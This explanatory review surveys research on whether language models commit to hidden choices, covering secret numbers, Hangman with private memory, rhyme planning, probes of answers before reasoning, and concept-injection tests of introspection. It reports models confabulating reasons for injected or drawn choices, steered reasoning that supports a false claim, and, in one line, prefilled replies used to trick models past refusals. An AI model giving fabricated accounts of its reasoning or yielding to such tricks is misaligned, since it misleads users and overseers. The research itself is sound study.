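With both kinds of help, the model had nothing to remember and only needed to look up two positions in a list. It still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. If every error led to a contradiction, even one error per 200 questions would produce contradictions in about 70% of 250-question games.

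Huang and colleagues conclude from the last row that the main difficulty is keeping the same object throughout the game. In games with rankings, naming the object raised the completion rate from 3.0% to 27.5%, which supports this conclusion. Without rankings, however, it raised the rate only from 13.5% to 21.0%, and the average game got slightly shorter. Completing a game also doesn't prove that the model committed to an object, because a model that always leaves at least one object possible never contradicts itself.

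The third test was based on a magic trick. The model is asked to think of four numbers, say 3, 8, 1 and 6, and repeat them to make 3, 8, 1, 6, 3, 8, 1, 6. Each number is now four places from its copy, so the fourth and eighth still match after the model moves some numbers from the front to the end. It then moves the first three numbers to somewhere in the middle, which brings the fourth to the front, and sets the fourth aside. The remaining steps eliminate everything except the last number, which is the copy of the one set aside.

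When models had to do this without writing anything out, the August version of GPT-4o named two matching numbers in 3 of 150 trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 39. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it replies, succeeded in all 150. However, because the trick works for any four numbers, a reasoning model can wait until the final instruction, then invent four numbers and run through the whole routine at once. DeepSeek-R1's perfect score therefore shows that it can carry out the steps, but not when it chose the numbers.

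### The same state after "DONE"

If a model's only record of the conversation is the visible text, it cannot hold different secret numbers in runs where that text is the same. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options, numbered 0 to 9, and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The testing software wrote the "DONE" itself, so the text up to that point was the same in every run.

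The internal state was therefore the same too. Shkolnikov's software saved that state at "DONE" and restored it before each new question. When asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across all ten, so nothing inside the model at "DONE" can explain why one run later names option 3 and another option 7.

The same would hold if the model had written "DONE" itself, as long as it wrote the same word each time. In ordinary chats, the acknowledgements vary, so one run may continue from "I've got one!" and another from "Okay, ready.", and their states then differ too. But the visible text still determines each state (rounding aside), so the secret number could differ between runs only if it depended on the wording of the acknowledgement.

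The models answered consistently with a secret choice when their hidden instructions stated one. When the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", option 8 received about 99.9% of the probability. Each option also had a two-digit value, which was 84 for option 8. When Shkolnikov asked for the value instead of the option number, both models gave the correct value in all 160 cases.

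Shkolnikov then let the decoder draw an option and added the result to the conversation. After that, the models' preferred answer matched the drawn option in about 99% of branches. Adding the random draw to the text was enough to commit a model to it, even though the same model would have been about as likely to continue with several of the other options before the draw.

When Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen their option and had them begin with "I chose index N because", they also justified whichever option had been drawn. In a control, the instructions contained both a choice and a reason (that 8 is an even-numbered option), and the models repeated that reason. So they could report a reason that was present earlier, but they also supplied one when none was. A reason might correctly describe why option 3 was fairly likely, but not why one run produced 3 and another produced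 7, since only the draw differed.

Shkolnikov calls it "deferred commitment" when a later report of a choice is mistaken for evidence that the choice already existed. For example, Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret at several points in a conversation and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift in runs where the model had only been told to choose. In one illustration, the successive answers were 3, 7, 1 and 8. The drift almost disappeared when the text stated a choice. Without a stated choice, the model had no earlier belief to change and answered each question afresh, based on the conversation so far.

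With identical states, the prompt and the weights could still fix a single option for every run. The evidence from these two models is against this. They reported a stated choice almost perfectly, so they would presumably have reported a fixed one with similar reliability, but their answers varied. The argument also allows for plans that a model forms and uses within one reply, such as a rhyme word chosen before writing the line that ends with it.

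### Why Hangman needs a private memory

In Hangman, a host chooses a word and shows a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host fills in the ones that occur. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz et al., 2026) offers a proof that a host whose only memory is the public conversation cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Secrecy means that at least two words fit the conversation until the rules settle which one it is. Consistency means that all the host's replies are correct for one fixed word.

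The proof uses two words that both fit the board. Suppose the board shows six blanks, and the word could be "planet" or "puzzle". The player guesses A. The host must put an A in the third blank if the word is "planet" and reply that there is no A if it is "puzzle". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so a host with no other memory must choose its reply with the same probabilities in both. If it puts an A in the third blank with probability $q$, it is correct with probability $q$ for "planet" and at most $1-q$ for "puzzle". No value of $q$ makes both probabilities 1. To avoid mistakes, the host would have to put something in the conversation that distinguishes the two words, and then the word would no longer be secret.

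This reasoning assumes that the host might have chosen either word. A host that always plays "planet" needs no memory, because it can work out each reply from the board and that word. Its replies are all consistent, and the board alone doesn't reveal the word, so the host satisfies both definitions. This exception is realistic because models often return to a default answer. However, anyone who has finished one game knows the word for the next.

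A host that has not chosen a word can also get through a single game without contradicting itself if each reply leaves at least one word possible. At the end it names one of the words that still fit, and the player cannot tell that it chose so late. However, a host with only public memory cannot choose different words in games that begin identically and then stick to the chosen word in each.

Baldelli and colleagues tested for this by copying games after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates, all of which fitted the board and one of which was the revealed word. The model passed if it had not leaked the word earlier, confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. Each figure comes from 50 games at a temperature of 0.3:

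| Memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private note, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The private note was text that only the model could see. A second call to the model updated it after each reply. One note recorded the word "puzzle", the letters guessed and the lives remaining. Four existing memory systems did no better than using the public conversation alone, with scores from 0% to 14%. They stored the rules and the player's guesses but not the secret word, because it had never appeared in the text they were summarising.

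The few passes without private memory are compatible with the theorem, because a model may answer the five questions correctly by chance, or every copy may default to the same word. Results were less clear-cut in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of those games with only the public conversation, 50% with one of the public memory systems, and 96% with a private note. Qwen3 32B, which had a strong tendency to give the illness away, passed 18% even with the note.

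Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial assistants in November 2025. In the first turn, Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning that recorded the word "GALAXY". When the player guessed A, the next summary referred to "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. The model had written down a choice before the first guess, and another run could have written a different one, but the choice didn't carry over to the next turn.

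ChatGPT and Claude also responded to the first guess as if they had chosen a word. All three assistants later agreed that they had no stored word, but this is weak evidence about their self-knowledge because they had been asked to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

### Reasoning kept between turns

Baldelli and colleagues describe chat systems that discard a model's reasoning after every reply, but many newer models can keep it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn by default. Older Claude models keep only the current turn's reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, its models began using earlier reasoning by default with the GPT-5.6 family, and GPT-6.1 Sol can also use it. Google's *Thought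 signatures* describes an encrypted record of Gemini's reasoning that an application can send back to preserve the reasoning across turns. The Claude and OpenAI systems show the user at most a summary of the reasoning.

Two conversations with such a model can look identical to the user and still contain different numbers. In its hidden reasoning, the model may choose 3 in one and 8 in the other before replying "DONE" in both. The states then differ, so Shkolnikov's argument doesn't apply. The Hangman theorem doesn't apply either, because the public conversation is no longer the only memory. The hidden reasoning, which the user can't read, is a written commitment like the sentence about index 8.

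Baldelli and colleagues got results between 82% and 98% when they kept all earlier reasoning, which suggests that this works in practice. Reasoning models could not benefit in Huang and colleagues' number test, because the acknowledgement was written in advance and the model had no turn of its own in which to choose a number.

Even when the reasoning is kept, it may not contain a number. Current Claude models adjust how much they reason to the request and may skip reasoning for a very simple one, such as a request to think of a number. A model may also give a different number from the one in its reasoning, as the version of DeepSeek-R1 in Coronado-Blázquez's counts often did.

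Earlier reasoning may also fail to reach the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude can build on earlier reasoning only if the application sends it back, and that the service drops it when the conversation moves to a model that can't read it. OpenAI's service omits it after a switch to another family of models. These pages describe the programming interfaces, and a chat application built on the same model may handle its history differently. That could explain how Gemini 3 lost "GALAXY" even though Google supports keeping reasoning, but the demonstration doesn't show what the application sent back.

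OpenAI's interface has a setting that includes or leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, which would make a direct test possible. A researcher could save a conversation in which a model states that it has chosen a number, then ask for the number many times from that point, half the time with the earlier reasoning and half without. If the reasoning contains the choice, the answers should be the same with it and vary without it. A second saved conversation should often produce a different number, again the same in every answer given with the reasoning. The test needs a prompt to which the model gives varied answers, because a model that nearly always picks 7 would answer 7 under both settings.

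## Topics and rhymes settled before they are written

A model that has agreed to keep a number secret doesn't need to choose one until the user asks for it. For other requests, it helps to choose earlier. If a line of verse will end in "rabbit", the words before it should lead there, so it helps to have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line. Several teams have looked inside models for choices like this before they appear in the text.

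### Narrowing the topic

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how many topics a model might still choose when it is about to reply. They used eight requests, including "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and similar requests about a sport, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 completions for each request at a temperature of 1, from both the base and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, and recorded each one's topic. For all eight requests, the tuned model named fewer different topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its completions.

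G. and Lindsey call this spread semantic entropy, to distinguish it from the entropy of the next token. If a model opens half its replies with "One" and half with "I" but always discusses pizza, its first token has 1 bit of entropy and its topic has 0.

The 50 completions all started from the same text, and so from the same internal state. If nearly all of them reach the same topic, the prompt and the weights had nearly settled it before the first token. Even if all 50 did, other topics would still be possible, since the Wilson interval for that result starts at 93%. The tally also can't show that the model represented the topic before it began writing, because the preference might take effect only when a sentence reaches the place where the name belongs.

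G. and Lindsey used prefills to look for a stored topic. They asked the model to describe haggis, kept the first few tokens of its reply ("Haggis is"), and placed them at the start of a reply to the open request about a food. They then measured the average entropy of tokens 6 to 300 in ten continuations. In the tuned model, entropy was higher after the open request than after the request about haggis, and the same held in the other seven domains. (One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, but the abstract and the plotted results match the direction given here.) In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request, perhaps because the prefill settled a topic that was still open.

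The higher entropy is consistent with the tuned model having already chosen another food. But "Haggis is" also has the wrong form for a reply to "Think of a food", which would normally begin by announcing a choice. A prefill that names the model's own default food in the same form, such as "Pizza is", would separate these explanations. If entropy rose just as much, the cause would be the form rather than the topic. G. and Lindsey have other evidence for a stored topic, from the model's judgments about whether someone had prefilled its reply.

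### Lower entropy on the model's own text

The tuned model's next-token predictions are also far more certain on its own writing than on web text. For the tuned Llama model, G. and Lindsey report a median entropy of 0.02 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. These medians are equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively.

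Web text differs from chat in many ways, so a fairer comparison uses other models' replies. Five tuned models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each was then given all five sets of replies as if it had written them. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. Since the other four models had lower entropy on their own replies than on Llama's, Llama's result can't be explained just by its style being easier to predict. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference.

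G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text, across families and sizes. In their comparison by size, however, models with around 2 billion parameters had about the same entropy on their own replies as on other models', while those with around 70 billion had 0.1 to 0.4 nats less on their own. In OLMo-3 32B, whose developer released a copy from each stage of training, the base model did not show the effect. It appeared after training on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and later stages extended it to other formats.

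Part of the explanation is how surprising the incoming text is. The surprise of a token with probability $p$ is $S=-\ln p$, so a token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats and one with 1% has 4.61. When a token comes from the model's own distribution, its expected surprise equals the entropy $H$ of that distribution. G. and Lindsey appended single tokens of varying likelihood to a fixed text and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line,

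$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

where $a$ is the sensitivity to unexpected surprise. If a token is exactly as surprising as expected, the first term on the right vanishes and only $\beta$ remains. Outside the chat format, $\beta$ was close to zero, so an ordinary token left the entropy much as it was. In the chat format it was strongly negative. With an invented value of −0.5, an entropy of 1 nat would fall to 0.5 after one ordinary token. The model also uses its internal record of surprise: when the researchers pushed its state in the direction associated with surprising tokens, entropy rose.

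G. and Lindsey describe the pattern as implicit recognition of the model's own text. The word "recognition" can suggest more than the measurements require. Text sampled from a model consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave high probability. If the model generally becomes more certain after unsurprising input, that would produce some of the effect without any representation of who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey don't think surprise explains all of the effect, and they leave the rest of the mechanism open.

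When a prompt has several valid answers, an early sampled word can shape the rest of the reply. Once the model has sampled "pizza", it continues with little uncertainty, even if "sushi" had been nearly as likely.

### A rhyme at the line break

The best-known evidence of a choice made several words in advance comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen "rabbit" before starting the second line or only on reaching the end of it.

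To find out, they trained a second network to approximate the model's computations with 30 million features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

They then changed these features and let the model write. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the ending. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like", but the line ending in "habit" didn't need a comparison.

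Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems. The line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, though with so few poems the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. One insertion of "rabbit" produced the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word. In the carrot couplet, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted "green" at each token of the prompt in turn, and this worked only at the line break.

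Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. The second network may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning its rhyme. They also chose the carrot couplet from the cases where their method worked. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

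The first line requires an ending that rhymes with "grab it" but leaves open whether that ending is "rabbit" or "habit". Most attempts to repeat the result in other models have changed the required rhyme, which is easier than changing which rhyming word the model uses and is weaker evidence of a choice.

### Rhymes in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, replaced the 30 million features with a much simpler method called steering. They averaged a model's internal state over many first lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and over many with another, such as "pain". The difference between the averages is a direction that they could add to the state for a new line:

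$$\mathbf{v}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{pain}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{sick}},\qquad \mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the state before the change, $\mathbf{h}'$ is the state after it, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B completed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

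Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching, which replaces the state at one position with the state from a run on a different prompt. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried both the original feature method and patching on small models. The three studies can be compared by what happened when the experimenters changed the state at the line break:

| Study | Models | Effect of a change at the line break |
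|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion parameters | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, almost none in the others |
| Jacopin | Four models, up to 2.6 billion parameters | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

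Changing the state at the last word of the first line worked much more widely, affecting all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models. But that position holds the word the model has to rhyme with, so steering there resembles editing the prompt. A model that used the first line's ending only when it reached the end of the second line would respond in the same way.

Ma and Rui also show why finding a future word inside a model is weaker evidence than changing it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal state. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the state at the line break than from the positions just after it. Yet only Gemma 3 27B relied on that state. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout.

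In Gemma 3 27B, control of the rhyme passed from the last word to the line break around the 30th layer, about halfway through the network. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Replacing only what these five heads had carried over from the rhyme word produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, close to the 63% from replacing the whole state. Both figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the confidence interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%.

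Jacopin inserted a word's features at the line break and let small models compose the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the inserted word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin also ran the usual test, in which the prompt stops just before the rhyme word. Steering worked almost exclusively at the final token, but random directions also had their largest effect there. Steering may therefore work best at that token because any intervention there has the most effect. Jacopin treats the results as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, since the models were far smaller and the features came from a different search. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the experiment on Haiku itself.

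### Writing towards the rhyme

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce both that word and a preceding context that suits it. Being able to predict later output from a model's internal representations isn't enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead even though the model isn't planning.

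Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the word that requires it. Qwen3 14B usually did. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and "an" became less likely when Hanna and Ameisen switched those features off. The smallest models always gave "a" a higher probability than "an".

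The same family of models showed much less planning in couplets. Steering towards a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time in the larger models, so some of them did carry the rhyme forward. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of each steered line and tested whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the words of the original line did, as they should have if the model had written towards that rhyme. With steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line.

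Maar and colleagues used a different test and reached a more positive conclusion. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the line with no sign that it needed to rhyme. All their models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which means that the earlier words already made that rhyme more likely.

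A line can pass this test if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme. "In the" often leads to "night" whatever came before. In some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen3 14B that represented a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When they used features of this kind to steer ordinary prose, the models often produced the word. The larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around it, but few outputs contained the word, prepared for it and stayed coherent. Preparing over a few words would explain both sets of results, and it requires much less planning than composing a whole line around "rabbit".

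### Answers that precede the reasoning

Researchers can also look for early decisions in reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the internal state of five instruction-tuned models just before the first word of reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Each probe's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

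Most scores were above 0.9, except on logical deduction, where they ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on deduction. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the model seems to have worked out many of its deduction answers while writing.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally strong steering in random directions did, and the written reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. One model's reasoning for its new answer included the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion was wrong.

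A model may still revise an answer that a probe can predict in advance, so accurate prediction does not show that the model has committed to the answer. On questions about anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect, with scores of at least 0.988. But when Cox and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in their steering results. They steered the model at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so some answers may have changed because steering affected the last few tokens directly, not because it altered a decision made before the reasoning. Steering rarely changed the answer in the one model they tested that was trained specifically to reason in writing.

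Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on two sets of tasks. Their accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end, and the early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

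At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and which way the model was steered. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The steering also continued while the model wrote in this experiment, so the results can't show that the initial state alone decided the outcome.

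Nearly all these questions also have a right answer or a best action, so a probe that predicts "implausible" may be detecting what the model knows about sport. Neither study tested whether a probe can predict a free choice, such as a favourite animal, before the model writes it.

### The same plan in every run

A probe that reads the model's state before the reply gets the same reading in every run of the same prompt, apart from rounding. A score of 0.95 means that it distinguishes well between different questions. If a model calls a tool in nine of ten runs of one request, the probe cannot identify the tenth run. It also cannot identify a completion about sushi when most of the 50 completions of a prompt are about pizza.

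In the couplet experiments, the researchers supplied the first line, and the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the line break in every run of the carrot prompt. Lindsey and colleagues sampled the second line 500 times per experiment to estimate how likely each ending was. The plan at the line break made those two words likely, and sampling determined which one the model wrote.

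When the model also writes the first line of a couplet, its plan for the second rhyme depends on the run. Suppose a user asks for a couplet about the sea. One run might end the first line with "night" and another with "shore". The model's states at the line break would then differ, and so would the candidates for the second rhyme. If the model works as Haiku did with the carrot couplet, it would commit to a rhyme before writing the first word of the second line, and that commitment would depend on the word the decoder had just drawn to end the first line. With the secret number after "DONE", by contrast, the visible text was identical across runs, so a run-specific choice had nothing to depend on.

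The choice of rhyme can also narrow as the model writes the line. Once it has sampled "like a starving", "habit" is no longer a sensible ending, even if "habit" and "rabbit" were almost equally likely at the line break. By that point the ending is nearly settled, partly by the original plan and partly by the words sampled since.

### Whether the model weighs alternatives

Two candidates being active at once doesn't show that a model is deliberating between them. Every model distribution ranks several candidates, and a ranking can exist without any comparison of what each option would lead to. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three easily confused claims: that a model represents a possible future, that it works out this future at the time, and that the result influences its choice. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

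Sion tested the first claim for options that a model rejects. Gemma 4 31B was given the rules of a small maze with two opening moves and replied with the better one. Sion then used probes to look for a location on the route the model had not taken. The main test, with criteria fixed in advance, counted a probe as correct only if it was right in both mazes of a matched pair. The probe was correct for 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple method that used only features of the text and the model's answer was correct for 19.5%.

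The failure was weak evidence about the model, because the same probe could not identify even locations named next to the chosen move in the prompt. In further exploration, an improved probe was right in up to 69% of pairs. However, the maze had only two locations at the relevant depth, and a control that identified the one on the chosen route and picked the other was right in 82% of pairs. Success therefore did not require any information about the rejected route.

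Sion therefore built pairs of mazes that kept the chosen route the same but swapped the correct and incorrect continuations of the rejected route. The probe now identified the correct continuation in 52.1% of cases, against 50% for guessing (p = 0.18), although it picked out the first location on the chosen route from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time. When the rules came in a different order, accuracy on the rejected route rose to 70.3%, which may reflect information attached to the location names as the model read them. Sion does not conclude from the negative result that the model ignored the rejected route, since another probe might find what this one missed.

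The carrot couplet provides better evidence on the first and third claims. "Habit" was active even though the model wrote "rabbit", and changing the candidates changed the line. How the model ranked them is less clear. "Rabbit" fits the story better because rabbits eat carrots, so a researcher could test whether meaning affects the ranking by changing the carrot to a cigarette and leaving the rest of the line alone. If "habit" then became the stronger candidate at the line break, the ranking would depend on the first line's meaning as well as its sound.

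## Asking a model whether it meant a word it was made to say

If a model chooses a rhyme or a topic before writing it, the state that holds the plan is still available later. When asked about its answer, the model could use that state as well as the visible text. Lindsey tested this in Anthropic's Claude models by inserting an answer into the model's reply and asking whether the model had meant to say it.

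Lindsey showed a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could give this reply without remembering anything, because it could reread the conversation and notice that "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To find out whether the models used anything else, Lindsey changed their internal state while they processed the sentence, without changing the text.

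### Concept injection

Lindsey calls the method concept injection. It is a form of the steering that other researchers used on couplets. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its state at the last token before the reply. Lindsey also recorded the state for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "glaciers", and subtracted their average. The remainder is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents what is specific to bread:

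$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}=\mathbf{h}_{\text{bread}}-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100}\mathbf{h}_b$$

As with the couplets, the software multiplies the vector by a strength and adds the result to the model's state, here at every token of the sentence about the painting.

Suppose a state had only three numbers. If it were (5, 1, 2) for "bread" and (3, 1, 4) on average for the other words, the vector would be the difference, (2, 0, −2). Adding it at strength 2 to a state of (1, 6, 3) would give (5, 6, −1). Real states contain thousands of numbers, and a network computes a new state for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of processing. Lindsey added each vector at the same layer it came from, trying layers throughout the network and five strengths.

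Lindsey describes the injection as retroactive. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked how changing an earlier turn could matter if the model rereads the whole conversation each time. It can matter because the software changes the states during the rereading. The model processes the sentence with "bread" added, then the prefilled word, then the question, and at each later token it can draw on the altered states.

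### Accepting the word

When researchers injected the matching concept, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the prefilled word as its own. It also made up an explanation of why the sentence had brought the word to mind. This is a confabulation, an explanation that sounds sincere but doesn't describe the process that produced the behaviour. In one example the model confidently gave a plausible explanation, but in the "bread" example the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it.

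Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word and measured the apology rate, the share of replies that called the word an accident. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. If a model first claimed to have meant the word and then retreated, as with "bread", the reply didn't count as an apology. These are the conditions for Opus 4.1:

| Concept injected | Where | Effect on apologies |
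|---|---|---|
| None | – | Baseline |
| The prefilled word | The sentence | Fewer apologies, at some layers |
| A random other word | The sentence | Less reduction than with the prefilled word |
| The prefilled word | The question about intention | No similar reduction |

Lindsey shows the size of the effect in charts but gives no percentages in the text. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones.

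The comparison between models uses each model's largest reduction at any combination of strength and layer, which makes the effect look somewhat bigger than it is. If the true apology rate were 90% at every setting, the lowest of 50 rates, each measured in 50 trials, would typically be about 80% by chance. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because Lindsey measured each reduction from whichever control had fewer apologies, and the effect in Opus 4.1 appeared within a particular range of layers. Lindsey also warns that the results may depend on the wording, which was the same in every trial.

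### Recomputing the answer or consulting an earlier state

Lindsey considers two ways a model could judge whether it meant a word. It could work out from the text what it would have said, ignoring any earlier plan, or it could compare the word with a prediction it had computed before the word appeared. Lindsey calls the second method introspective because it relies on an earlier internal state.

The controls favour the second explanation. The injection left the words of the conversation unchanged, so a model that recomputed its answer from those words alone would have kept apologising. A general disturbance would have had the same effect whichever concept Lindsey injected. If thinking about bread made the model more likely to accept the word "bread", injecting the concept at the question should also have stopped the apology. The model's reply depended on a matching concept being present before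 the prefilled word.

A commenter in the online discussion proposed a more mundane explanation, that the injection makes the sentence itself seem related to bread, so the model finds "bread" reasonable when it recomputes its answer. Lindsey tested for one kind of distortion by asking the model to copy out the sentence during the injection. In a related experiment with the same sentences, Opus 4.1 could do this at moderate injection strengths. But a model might copy every word correctly and still represent the meaning differently, so the test doesn't rule out the commenter's explanation. Lindsey also acknowledges that a model could draw on states anywhere between the raw text and a finished prediction.

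The injection reduced apologies most at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. In the related experiment, Lindsey injected a concept at the sentence and let the model name its own word. Opus 4.1 did best at this when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through the network, but injecting there did not reduce apologies. If the model judged its intention by looking up the word it had been about to say, the injection that best made it say "bread" should also have made it accept "bread". The stored information may therefore be an earlier or less specific form of the plan. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms to report a thought and to check an output against one.

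Lindsey suggests that the check might depend on attention heads that compare the output with what the model's earlier states led it to expect, but did not look for such heads. Such a check would be useful outside the laboratory, because people sometimes prefill a reply to trick a model into complying with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train models to resist this.

### A false report of intention

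The experimenter supplied "bread" in every trial, whether or not the software injected the concept, so "It was an accident" was always the right answer. The injection altered the model's state, which caused it to claim wrongly that it had meant the word and then to give an explanation.

Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. The state must influence the report internally, so that the model isn't just inferring its state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own, and not merely have an impulse to say a word. Lindsey did not directly show that this last condition was met.

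The "bread" trials are good evidence of grounding, because changing the model's internal state changed its report. They also show that a grounded report can still be wrong about where the word came from if something else has altered that state.

The altered report might still be partly right. With "bread" injected, the model might have answered "bread" if the software had let it choose. In that case, the model is right about what it would have said but wrong about what produced the word in its answer.

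The random words also made the test easy, because hardly any of them fit their sentences. Suppose a model would have answered "crooked" 60% of the time and "art" 30% of the time. If the experimenter prefilled "art", it would match the model's predictions as well as if the decoder had sampled it. Although comparing a word with the model's predictions can show that the word was unlikely, it can't show whether the experimenter or the decoder chose a likely word.

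### Injections in open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's internal states, so they have used open-weight models. Most have repeated another test in Lindsey's paper, in which the experimenter tells the model that a "thought" may have been injected and asks whether it detects one. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported one.

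Results in open-weight models are mixed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. Weak injections had no visible effect on the answer, and strong ones made the model name the concept amid nonsense. The experiment used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, either of which could have contributed to the failure. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect injections. But the models often noticed something unusual, couldn't say what it was, and made up a concept instead.

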